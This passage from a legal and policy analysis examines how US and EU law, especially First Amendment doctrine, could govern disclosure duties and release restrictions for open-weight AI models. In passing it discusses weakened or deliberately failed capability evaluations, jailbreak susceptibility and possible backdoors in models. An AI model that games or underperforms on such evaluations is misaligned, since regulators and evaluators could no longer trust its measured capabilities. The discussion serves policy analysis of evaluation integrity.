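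Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for the largest Llama 3.1 model, enough to lose the exemption even if the licence met every condition. Such a developer must meet all four duties in Article 53. Under Article 55 it must also evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity, though cybersecurity does little to keep weights secret once the developer has published them.

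Most of this paperwork goes to the AI Office, not the public, and officials must protect the trade secrets in it. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

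California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely more on publication. Both cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and place extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

SB 53 requires every covered developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model. The report gives the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use, much like a short model card. A large developer must add summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also publish and follow a safety framework explaining how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities and what it will do about them. "Deploy" includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, so posting weights counts. The law has no exemption for open models.

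New York's requirements are similar. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes the RAISE Act's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers death or serious injury to "more than fifty people" or over $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, including thefts of weights that lead to injury. If the developer had published the weights deliberately, the injury would have to be reported only if it fit another category.

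| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Extra duties presumed above 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations; extra duties above $500 million revenue | Same as California |
| For the public | Training-content summary | Transparency report; safety framework from large developers | Transparency report; safety framework from large developers |
| For the government | Technical documentation, on request | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | Incident reports; registration of large developers |
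| Status | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

New York opened its AI safety registration portal on 10 November 2026. A first violation can cost up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), which adds that a comparable Illinois law, SB 315, starts in 2027. A week after the portal opened, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three state laws as measures on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

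These laws do not set a capability threshold for releasing weights. Each developer sets its own danger levels, and SB 53 does not forbid a release because of a bad test result. The laws also do not fully cover many open-weight developers. A laboratory with less than $500 million in revenue must publish the basic report and report critical safety incidents, but it does not have to provide risk assessments. A capable distilled model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations falls outside both laws.

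### How far American law allows compelled disclosure

Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that a court reviewing a disclosure law under the First Amendment may apply strict scrutiny or one of two less demanding tests for commercial speech. The result often depends on which test the court picks.

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisement. The lawyer had told potential clients that they would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Court let Ohio require the missing information. Under this test, the government can compel a disclosure that is "purely factual and uncontroversial" if it is reasonably related to a substantial government interest and not unduly burdensome. Courts uphold most of the disclosure laws they review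 this way.

The middle test, from *Central Hudson*, is a form of intermediate scrutiny. The government must have a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance it without being more extensive than necessary. A company can therefore argue that the state could have asked for less.

In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court made *Zauderer* harder to use. California had required pregnancy centres that opposed abortion to post a notice about state-funded services, including abortion. The notice was factual, but the Court said abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic" and refused to apply *Zauderer*'s lenient test.

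Lower courts have since disagreed about what makes a fact controversial. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, let a city require warnings that radiation exposure from a phone carried in a pocket might exceed federal guidelines. Later rulings rejected cancer warnings for the weedkiller glyphosate and for acrylamide, a chemical found in some cooked foods, because scientists disagreed about the danger. That reasoning is a problem for AI safety warnings, since experts disagree about nearly every serious AI risk. A state that made developers print "this model could help someone build a biological weapon" would have trouble calling the statement uncontroversial.

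*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) limited *Zauderer* on different grounds. California had required social media companies to report how they moderated categories of content such as hate speech and misinformation. The Ninth Circuit held that these reports were not commercial speech and applied strict scrutiny, but it suggested that a state could require companies to disclose their terms of service and existing moderation policies.

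That leaves room for laws like SB 53. A safety framework is a company policy, and requiring the company to publish it looks permissible. But SB 53 also dictates which topics the framework must address, as the social media law did with its categories. Those topics are less political, but a company could still argue that the state is making it discuss risks on the state's terms.

### xAI's suits against California and Colorado

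xAI's two suits concern other laws. In California it is challenging AB 2013, which requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data, including its sources, approximate size and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. The company also argues that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation.

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare models on the market. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that he leaned towards calling them factual and uncontroversial but applied *Central Hudson* because the Supreme Court has used *Zauderer* only for misleading advertising. He also thought it was too early to decide whether the law demanded more than necessary, and warned that xAI might well win later.

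xAI appealed, and on 18 November it asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, the institute, which normally defends speakers against the government, sides with California and argues for wide leeway for laws that provide accurate information about commercial products. *XAI LLC v Bonta* (2026), a brief filed in July, also defends the law and argues that commercial speech includes more than offers to sell something.

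The Colorado case has become less informative. In April 2026 xAI challenged a law against "algorithmic discrimination" that also required AI developers to disclose certain information. The Justice Department moved to join the suit on 24 April, its first intervention against a state AI law (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). But the department relied on equal protection (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, 2026), so its claim would not settle anything about compelled speech.

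A magistrate judge then paused enforcement at the request of all three parties. According to HR Dive (2026), the order gave xAI 28 days after a replacement law to amend its complaint or seek an injunction. By July, Colorado had repealed the original law (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). A ruling on its disclosure rules therefore looks unlikely, which leaves California as the case to watch.

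### Is a model card a product label or an opinion?

The best recent guide to mandated evaluations and model cards is a divided Ninth Circuit panel's ruling of 9 November 2026 on two California laws that require large companies to report on climate change. The panel treated three kinds of report differently.

Under a Ninth Circuit ruling on SB 253, California can require companies to disclose emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. The majority treated these disclosures as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. It compared the figures to "product warnings in capital markets", as quoted in WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026).

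By contrast, the court held that reporting emissions by suppliers and customers was not commercial speech, because those emissions depend on what other people do. The requirement to report them probably failed strict scrutiny.

Reports on climate-related financial risk probably failed too. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that companies would have had to predict future laws, lawsuits and reputational damage, and judge how climate change should affect their strategy. The court saw these as value-laden judgments on a contested political subject.

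A model card can contain all three kinds of statement. The table extends the climate ruling and *X Corp.* to AI, which is a guess about how judges would reason.

| Statement in a model card | Closest comparison | Outlook for a legal duty to publish it |
|---|---|---|
| Training hardware, data sources, release date | A company's own emissions | Good |
| Score on a named test, with the method | A company's own emissions | Fairly good |
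| The developer's existing safety policy | Existing moderation policies | Fairly good |
| Chance that the model will contribute to a catastrophe | Climate-risk report | Poor |
| How other people modify and use the weights | Emissions by suppliers and customers | Poor |

On this reading, a model card is mostly factual, like a product label, with some opinion mixed in. A legislator who wants the law to survive a court challenge should ask for the test, the number of attempts and the score, and let the regulator judge what the score means. Sokhansanj and Arnold similarly advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments. They also suspect that judges are warier of disclosures that make a product look harmful, so judges may be less willing to uphold a requirement to disclose a bad score on a bioweapons test than one to disclose the size of a dataset.

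The summaries of catastrophic risk assessments that SB 53 requires are the part of the law most open to legal challenge. A court could treat a statement such as "our model gives little help to someone making a virus" as a test finding or as a prediction about a disputed danger. California could reply that nobody argues in favour of mass casualties, whereas climate policy divides the political parties. That reply seems right, but it may not persuade a court after the glyphosate ruling.

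Under strict scrutiny, a state must use less burdensome means if they would work, and the climate ruling suggested that California could produce its own emissions estimates. Once a model's weights are published, the state can likewise download and test them itself. Its case for compelling a developer to report test results is therefore strongest before release, when only the developer has the model.

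This could change soon, because the ruling decided only whether to block the laws while the case continues, and WilmerHale expected the losing side to seek further review, possibly from the Supreme Court.

### Evaluations that are dangerous to publish

Publishing an evaluation can itself create risks. To test whether a model can help someone grow a dangerous virus, testers need questions about how to do it and correct answers for marking. If they publish both, readers can get that help without the model. Reports on hacking tests can reveal unfixed flaws in real software, and a report on how testers got past a model's safeguards can serve as instructions.

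Publishing a test can also ruin it, even if its contents are harmless. Developers train models on text from the public web, so once the questions and answers are there, later models may score well because they have memorized them. This can happen by accident or on purpose, and no one can tell which from the score alone. This is one justification for the secret tests in the 2026 voluntary framework, though secrecy also stops a developer from checking whether a test is any good.

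White and colleagues' openness framework asks developers to publish in full any benchmark they invent, which does not suit tests of this kind. A regulator could instead ask for a public account of what the test measured and how the model scored, and keep the questions and transcripts in a private file.

SB 53 roughly does this. A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted versions for five years.

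But redaction can remove most of what a reader wanted. For example, an outside evaluator might study a developer's internal data and conclude that the developer's models are improving much faster than before. The developer might let the evaluator publish that conclusion but black out most of the evidence, arguing that the details could help rivals speed up too.

That reason could be both sincere and commercially convenient, and outsiders couldn't tell how much each motive mattered. The assessment would still be more useful than a redacted report from the developer alone, because the evaluator saw the evidence and had no product to protect.

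Regulators also need to see the evidence. An official can't use a capability threshold to decide whether a company may release weights worth a great deal of money if the main evidence is blacked out.

### Would a capability threshold discourage testing?

A developer who will lose the right to release a model if it scores badly has a reason not to test it. Suppose a release is worth $200 million and the developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a proper test would put the model over the limit. Then testing has an expected cost of:

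0.10 × $200 million = $20 million

A fine of $1 million, the most that SB 53 allows for one violation, would not change the decision of a developer who cared only about money. SB 53 doesn't block releases, so it creates this problem only in part, but a law that blocked them would need far larger fines.

Developers are more likely to respond to these requirements by running weak tests. A developer could give the model one try at each task instead of fifty, leave the fine-tuned versions untested, and truthfully report a score of 5 percent when a determined user would get 92 percent.

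Developers may be more candid in confidential filings to a regulator than in reports that customers and journalists can read. New York already exempts incident reports from its public records law. But a developer could still owe the $20 million, because the regulator can act on what it reads in private. Requiring confidential filings can also raise First Amendment problems. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit also blocked a California law requiring online services to assess risks to children, even though the services would have submitted those assessments to the state confidentially.

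Outside testers are a better answer because the developer no longer chooses the tests. They need the developer to give them access before release, so the law would have to guarantee that access and set minimum terms, such as enough time and permission to fine-tune the model. A tester that gets most of its income from one laboratory may also be reluctant to fail that laboratory's model.

A safe harbour, which protects a company from some legal liability if it meets certain conditions, could reward good testing. A simple version would shield developers from penalties based on dangers they found and reported promptly. The regulator would still need the power to stop the release, or the threshold would have no effect.

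The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a more ambitious trade. American laboratories want an antitrust exemption so that they can cooperate against threats such as distillation. They would get it if they agree to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation.

The proposal could give some laboratories a reason to want their models to fail. The institute says the leading laboratories keep even older models closed partly because they fear distillation, and a laboratory that wanted the exemption without the releases would benefit from a failed test. Evaluators would have to check for results made to look worse than they should, as well as better.

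The incentive objection is mostly an argument against letting a developer decide whether and how to test. A law could use compute to decide who must test, roughly as the EU does, and capability to decide what happens next. Skipping the test would then break the law, whatever the result would have been.

This still misses small distilled models that fall below the compute threshold. If their weights are public, the government can test them without the developer's help. American officials have already tested DeepSeek's models this way, though only after anyone could download them. According to the Manhattan Institute, the officials found them much easier to jailbreak than American models.

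## Whether weights and code are protected speech

No American court has ruled on whether model weights are speech. Courts have ruled on encryption software, design files for plastic pistols, and a program that unlocks DVDs. Both sides of the debate over weights argue from those cases.

A judge has to decide whether the First Amendment covers a file of model weights and, if it does, how good a reason the government needs for restricting it. A developer can therefore win on coverage and still lose the case. That happened in the litigation over DeCSS, a program for decrypting DVDs, and it could easily happen with weights.

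### Bernstein and encryption code

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. He wanted to publish a paper about it along with the source code, the version of a program that people write and read. Export rules required him to ask the State Department for permission, which it refused for both the paper and the code, according to Rozenshtein (2024) in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*.

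A federal district court ruled for Bernstein, holding that the source code was speech, just as the paper was. It suggested that object code, the machine-readable version, was protected too. In May 1999 a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit also ruled for him, but on narrower grounds. The majority relied on evidence that cryptographers use source code to state their ideas precisely and let colleagues test them. It expressed "no opinion" on object code, because it had no evidence that anyone used it to express ideas. The dissenting judge thought even the source code was "a building tool".

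On 30 September, less than five months after issuing the opinion, the court agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel, and Chief Judge Hug's order in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) withdrew the opinion. The government then let Bernstein post Snuffle, so the larger panel never ruled.

*Bernstein* is therefore not binding precedent, though people often cite it for more than the judges decided. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which represented Bernstein, credits the case with "establishing code as speech". Rozenshtein reads it more narrowly, and more accurately, to mean that code can be speech but isn't automatically speech.

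Mark and Scher make the opposite mistake, writing that the Ninth Circuit found object code unprotected when the court had left the question open. Because they compare weights to object code, this mistake makes their conclusion about weights look more settled than it is.

### Junger, Corley and the audience for code

Peter Junger, a law professor, challenged the same export rules because he wanted to post encryption code he had written to show how computers work. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit went further than the Ninth, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, much as musicians use scores that most people can't read. The judges didn't ask for evidence that anyone used the code this way. But because code also makes computers perform tasks, they chose intermediate scrutiny, and they sent the case back without deciding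 whether the export rules would pass.

*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) is more useful for thinking about weights. Eric Corley had posted the source and object code of a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, and federal copyright law forbade distributing such programs. The Second Circuit asked who was receiving the code:

- A computer: commands to a machine are never speech.
- A person using the program: the communication may be speech, depending on whether it engages the user's mind.
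- Another programmer: both source code and object code can be speech, because a programmer can learn something from them.

The court still ruled against Corley. It applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the ban because Congress had targeted what the program made a computer do, rather than what programmers might learn from it.

Weights have three audiences: the computer whose calculations they direct, the ordinary people who talk to the resulting chatbot, and some researchers who study the numbers. *Corley* therefore doesn't clearly settle whether the First Amendment covers weights, but it should help a government that wants to restrict them because of what they do.

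Later courts have mostly followed this pattern, as Mark and Scher show. An engineer charged with illegally exporting software that simulated nuclear reactors argued that code is speech, but a district court let the charge stand. Judges in these cases have disagreed about whether the software was speech, but they have generally accepted the government's reasons for regulating its function.

### The pistol files

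The latest appeals court ruling is less favorable to software publishers. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files that let anyone with a 3D printer make a working single-shot pistol with no serial number. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files to people in the state who don't have a gun manufacturer's licence. The company and the Second Amendment Foundation sued, and the case moved between courts in Texas and New Jersey for years.

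On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit ruled for New Jersey in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. Judge Krause (2026) wrote that the First Amendment covers some code but not "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". Defense Distributed had argued that the amendment covers all code.

The panel did not decide whether these files were speech, because the plaintiffs had given too little information about them in the complaint. The company's collection included files ready to print, but also plain text about assembling guns and about federal firearms law. The plaintiffs didn't specify which of the more technical files were ready to print, and they had declined the trial judge's invitation to add details.

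The Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) says the dismissal rested largely on technicalities and gaps in the record. That is fair about the pistol files, but the panel did reject the theory that all code is speech, which is the theory an AI developer would most like to use. A developer suing in the Third Circuit would now need to describe each file in the repository and show how people use it to communicate.

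The ruling also helps anyone drafting a rule based on what a file can do. The plaintiffs said New Jersey's law was too vague, because a file that "may be used" to print a gun could be useless to a less skilled programmer. Krause replied that the only question under the law is whether the file can program a printer to make a gun, whatever else it can do, and that juries decide such technical questions every day. A law on models that can break into computer systems could use similar wording, although it is much easier to test whether a file can print a pistol than whether a model gives meaningful help to someone growing a virus.

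On 10 April the Third Circuit refused to rehear the case (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In August Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more". Most recently, in September, the Court directed New Jersey to respond (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*). A win for Defense Distributed would only partly help AI developers, because they would still have to show that weights communicate something.

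### Nobody reads weights

The argument against protecting weights starts from the idea that speech is communication between people. Rozenshtein compares the source code for a toy model with a list of the model's weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even an expert can't tell what the numbers mean without running the model or analysing it with other software. At one weight per second, a person would need about 89,000 years to read Kimi K3's weights. The main problem is that a reader can't learn anything from even one page of them. Their length matters less, since a large library would also take many lifetimes to read.

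Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein point out in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* that people write the training code, which sets the weights, but nobody writes the weights themselves. Under the Supreme Court's usual test, conduct such as burning a flag is expressive if someone meant to convey a particular message and the audience would probably understand it. In their view, publishing weights fails both parts of the test.

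Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, also conclude that sharing weights is conduct, not speech, because weights are mainly machine-readable parameters that people don't use to talk to each other. They treat a model's outputs separately and accept that listeners may have rights in those.

Mark and Scher agree about weights but would probably treat the training and inference algorithms as protected speech. Engineers write these algorithms in ordinary programming languages, discuss them and learn them in graduate courses. Mark and Scher add that a company's private code may get less protection than code used in academic research, like Bernstein's.

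Some people do study weights, which is the weak point in this argument. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a model represent, and they need the weights to check each other's findings. Rozenshtein answers that even if weights count as scientific data, like the output of a seismograph, people mainly use them to run models.

He also borrows an argument from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who criticised *Junger* by imagining a new kind of padlock. Taking the padlock apart may be the best way to learn how it works, but that doesn't make it speech, because by that reasoning everything would be speech about itself.

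Kerr's argument is convincing for a product that a few people happen to study, but less so for something published in order to be studied. The Allen Institute publishes training snapshots that are useful mainly for research, which looks like, or at least close to, the "intended expressive use" Krause had in mind. Moonshot AI would have a harder time claiming the same for Kimi K3, which it released mainly for people to use. Courts could therefore treat two files of the same kind differently, depending on evidence of who downloads them and why.

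### Are language models themselves expressive?

Paradis (2024) argues in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* that weights deserve more protection than inference code, the reverse of Mark and Scher's ranking. In his view, inference code is a set of instructions, and courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny to restrictions on instructions. He treats weights as data, which in a language model represents a huge body of human writing that developers have selected and balanced with some care. If the writing is speech and selecting it is editing, the model should get as much protection as the writing and editing that went into it. A law on the size or release of language models would then face strict scrutiny. Paradis doesn't extend this argument to models of protein folding or the game of Go.

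He answers the objection that people can't read weights by comparing them to a compact disc. People can't read the pits in a disc either, and software has to decode them, but the music is still speech. He also argues that speech doesn't need a definite meaning, because the First Amendment protects instrumental music.

A compact disc is a poor comparison for model weights. A disc plays the same song every time, and the song is what the musician wanted people to hear. A model gives different answers to different prompts, and those answers may contradict each other or express ideas its developer has never thought about. Paradis concedes that weights are far more abstract than a compressed recording but doubts that the difference matters under existing law. It probably does under the Third Circuit's approach, which depends on actual and intended use.

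Paradis makes a better argument by comparing a model trained only on Fox News transcripts with one trained only on MSNBC transcripts. They would give different answers, and a law that allowed only one of them would plainly be censorship. But this supports strict scrutiny of laws that restrict models for their opinions. A law that restricted both models because each could break into a power station wouldn't raise the same problem.

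### From outputs back to weights

Much of the writing on AI and free speech concerns model outputs rather than the right to publish weights. *AI + 1A*, by Barthold (2026), a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, gives the fullest argument for protecting outputs. Barthold argues that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and that developers act as editors when they choose training data and decide how a model should behave.

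Barthold bases the point about editing on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which a majority of the Supreme Court described social media companies' ranking and removal of posts as protected editorial activity. Barthold acknowledges that this part of the opinion wasn't strictly necessary to the result.

Some judges and scholars doubt that a chatbot's output is protected speech. In a 2025 case over a teenager's suicide, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss a claim against the chatbot company Character.AI on First Amendment grounds because she doubted that a human had made an expressive choice about what the chatbot wrote. The case later settled. Salib argues that without a communication from a protected speaker there is no protected speech. Barthold replies that Jackson Pollock didn't know exactly where his paint would land either. That is a good reply, but Pollock looked at the finished canvas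 before he showed it to anyone, which a chatbot company generally doesn't do with each response.

Even if Barthold is right about outputs, the argument from editing gives little support for protecting weights. The developer of a closed model makes the same choices about data and behaviour without publishing the weights, so a ban on publishing them would not restrict those choices. The ban would be a heavier burden for a university that could afford to post a model but not to host it for the public. Even then, the government would be restricting a way of distributing the model, not the editorial choices in it, which suggests intermediate scrutiny.

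The right to receive information offers stronger support for protecting weights and code. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made a bookseller criminally liable for having an obscene book in his shop even if he didn't know what was in it. He would have stocked fewer books to protect himself, leaving his customers with less to read. Barthold infers that the government can't avoid readers' rights by cutting off the supply of reading material.

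Rozenshtein accepts part of this. He thinks a restriction on weights might violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model, just as a ban on selling a video game would, even though nobody reads the game's object code. He adds that most people use models through the cloud and don't need the weights. That is true, but the people who would sue do need them. They might be a clinic that can't send patient records to an outside company, or a novelist whose plots the hosted models refuse to discuss. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) to the NTIA argues that the First Amendment limits restrictions on both publishing and using open models, and its claim about use looks stronger.

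Users' claims matter even more because many open-weight models are Chinese. The Supreme Court has held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so Moonshot AI probably couldn't bring a free-speech claim from Beijing, but its American users could.

They would probably cite *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). Corliss Lamont wanted to receive the *Peking Review*, a Chinese magazine. A federal law let the Post Office hold back "communist political propaganda" unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Court struck down the requirement because it burdened Lamont's right to receive the magazine.

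Whether *Lamont* would protect someone downloading Kimi K3 depends on the government's reason for stopping them. The postal law in *Lamont* singled out mail for its political message. A rule against Kimi K3 because it repeats Beijing's views on Taiwan would do the same, unlike a rule based on the risk that it might contain a backdoor. Officials who want to restrict Chinese models should therefore be careful about complaining of propaganda, since a court may treat those complaints as the reason for the restriction.

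### Which file gets which test

The table shows how these cases would apply to a typical repository under a law that restricts publication and targets what the files can do, not the opinions in them. Where the law is unsettled, the last column is a prediction.

| File | Is it speech? | Likely test for a restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Technical report or research paper | Yes | Strict scrutiny or the rules on prior restraint |
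| Model card and test results | Yes | The same for a ban; often looser for a duty to publish |
| Training and inference source code | Probably | Intermediate scrutiny |
| Compiled inference program | Unsettled | Intermediate scrutiny, or none |
| Weights | Unsettled | Intermediate scrutiny, or none; strict on Paradis's view |
| Adapter | Unsettled | The same as weights |
| System prompt or statement of the model's values | Probably | Strict scrutiny if the government dictates its contents |

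Sorting files by whether people can read them works poorly for the system prompt, in the last row, which is in plain English but written for a machine. Under *Corley* a command to a computer isn't speech, yet the developer may also publish the prompt so that people can judge how it wants its product to behave. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, argues that regulating the contents of documents that set a model's values raises First Amendment problems. That seems right, particularly when the document takes positions on politics or morality.

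The legal test for weights also depends on the danger the law addresses. When a model breaks into a computer system, its outputs are commands to machines, which would not be speech under *Corley*. When a model explains how to grow a virus, its output is text for a person to read. A court might well find that a law against models that give such explanations is content-based and apply strict scrutiny. Mark and Scher expect that laws on biological risk may run into this problem, because the safety tests check what the model writes.

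Mark and Scher think such a law could still survive. Their main precedent is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to train designated terrorist groups to resolve disputes peacefully, without having to prove that the groups were about to attack. But that law covered help given to particular groups, and the Court stressed that people could still speak independently on any subject. A developer who posts weights for the whole world isn't working with a terrorist group, so *Holder* offers less support than Mark and Scher suggest.

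### How a weights rule would do under intermediate scrutiny

Under intermediate scrutiny, a government defending a weights rule could easily show that its aim is important enough, since courts have accepted much less important ones, such as saving energy and preventing petty crime. It could also argue that its aim is unrelated to suppressing ideas. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein compare such a rule to a ban on fires during a dry year, which isn't censorship even though it stops protesters from burning effigies.

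The government would have the most trouble showing that the rule works. In the *Turner Broadcasting* cases of the 1990s, about cable television, the Supreme Court wanted evidence that the harm was real and that the law would reduce it directly. If Congress forbade an American company to release a model when a Chinese one with similar abilities was already on ModelScope, the company's lawyers would argue that the ban prevented very little harm. They might be right, and that would make the ban harder to defend under the First Amendment.

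The government would have a stronger case for restricting a model well ahead of anything public, because even a short delay could be useful and intermediate scrutiny doesn't require a perfect solution. But it would need evidence from tests of that particular model, since a general worry about open weights probably wouldn't be enough.

Strict scrutiny would create more difficulties for the government. A developer could point out that the law covers open models but leaves equally capable closed ones on sale, even though closed models have also caused serious incidents. The government could fairly reply that the developer of a closed model can cut off abusive customers and repair its filters. It would then have to explain why milder measures, such as staged release or a duty to warn the makers of vulnerable software first, would not be enough. Mark and Scher note that the Supreme Court requires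 tailoring to be narrow, not perfect.

### Does a ban on weights burden the rest of the repository?

If the government bans only the weights, the developer can still publish the paper, the model card and the code. These are less useful without the weights, because readers can't repeat the paper's tests or check them for mistakes. Testing by colleagues helped persuade the *Bernstein* majority that source code was expressive. In their 2024 comment to the NTIA, the Center for Democracy and Technology, Mozilla and others warned that export controls on weights might "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue".

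If a rule bars a developer from releasing weights but not from publishing a paper about them, readers will find it harder to check the paper's results. A court would probably treat this as an incidental burden on speech. A chemist can likewise publish a paper about a nerve agent's effects but has no right to mail samples to readers who want to check the results. The comparison is imperfect because weights might have a claim to be speech, while a sample of nerve agent has none. But the developer can still say everything the paper says.

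Careless drafting could force the government to defend an unintended ban on papers. This would happen if a law borrowed the broad definition of "software" in Kimi K3's licence, or if Hugging Face were ordered to take down a whole repository.

New Jersey's law on 3D-printed guns covers only code and instructions in the form of a digital model that can program a printer, so it leaves out an essay about a printable pistol. A weights law could likewise name the kinds of file it covers and require hosts to remove only those. Storing weights in the same folder as a paper is unlikely to protect them, since a court would have no reason to treat the folder as one piece of speech.

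### Freedman and a licence to release weights

If weights are speech, a law requiring developers to get permission before releasing them would be a prior restraint, and the government would need suitable procedures as well as a good reason.

The leading case is about films. Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore in 1962 without first submitting it to Maryland's censors, and the state convicted him. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the censors could delay a film for too long before any judge looked at their decision. From *Freedman* and related cases, Mark and Scher list four safeguards that a licensing system for speech needs:

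- clear standards for granting or refusing a licence
- a prompt decision
- access to a court
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal

The rules are looser when officials don't consider content. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court held that a city could require permits for large events in its parks without following *Freedman*'s procedures. Mark and Scher think a licence based on neutral safety tests might qualify for the same treatment. But the Court still required standards clear enough to stop officials from favouring some applicants.

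Vagle proposes building First Amendment protections into any licensing system for weights, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. This is sensible because if courts later decide that weights are speech, a judge could block a system that lacks these safeguards, possibly just as a dangerous model is about to come out. If courts decide that weights aren't speech, the safeguards will have added little more than some paperwork and a few court hearings. The panel in *Bernstein* objected to the encryption rules partly because they lacked safeguards of this kind.

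The federal review framework of 2026 would need substantial changes before it could become a licensing system. It is voluntary now, so *Freedman* probably doesn't apply. Its 30-day limit would work well in a mandatory system, but its secret passing score would not, because a developer can't challenge a refusal without knowing what it had to show. The government could publish the standard, such as the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help, but keep the test questions secret and let a judge see them in private.

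If the agency misses its deadline, the logic of *Freedman* favours the speaker, since a censor who could block speech by waiting would never have to prove anything. But nobody can recall released weights, whereas a state that wrongly lets a cinema show a film can still stop the next screening. A law could require the agency to ask a judge for more time before the deadline and give a reason specific to that model. If the agency did not ask, the developer could publish. Officials would dislike this, but if delay had no consequences for the agency, it could hold back a model until it was obsolete.

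Safeguards also have to work in practice. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein, who defended California's SB 1047, say the state would have violated the Constitution if it had rejected developers' safety certificates without reading them or set standards it knew nobody could meet. They also say that a test set in good faith can be lawful even if no current model passes it. A judge may struggle to tell such a test from one that officials designed for everyone to fail, which is another reason to publish the standard.

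### The Supreme Court's other limits

Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. One obstacle unrelated to speech is the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress before it decides matters of great economic and political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that a licensing system for AI models would need a new statute. An agency that tried to create one under its existing powers could lose in court before the judges considered the First Amendment.

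The Court has deferred more to Congress on national security. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), a decision Barthold thinks was wrong, it upheld a law that would ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny and accepted the government's concern about China collecting Americans' data.

The government could cite that ruling to defend a law against hosting Chinese models, but the concern about data doesn't apply as easily. TikTok's app sent information about its users to the company. An American who runs Kimi K3 on a private server sends Moonshot AI nothing, unless the software around the model has been tampered with. Congress would need evidence of some other danger, such as hidden backdoors.

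## Whether the government may stop the publication of AI research

The government's best argument for restricting weights and code is that they make computers do things. That argument doesn't apply to a technical report, which only gives people information. American free-speech law provides some of its strongest protection against orders forbidding publication, and the government would almost certainly lose unless it could prove that the particular report was about to cause a disaster.

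Some AI safety researchers still want governments to restrict papers, because publishing a better training method can spread dangerous abilities just as leaking weights can. They base their proposal on the control of nuclear secrets. Only one court has ruled directly on whether the government can use that control to stop the press from publishing, and the case ended after a newspaper printed the secret.

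### The Pentagon Papers test

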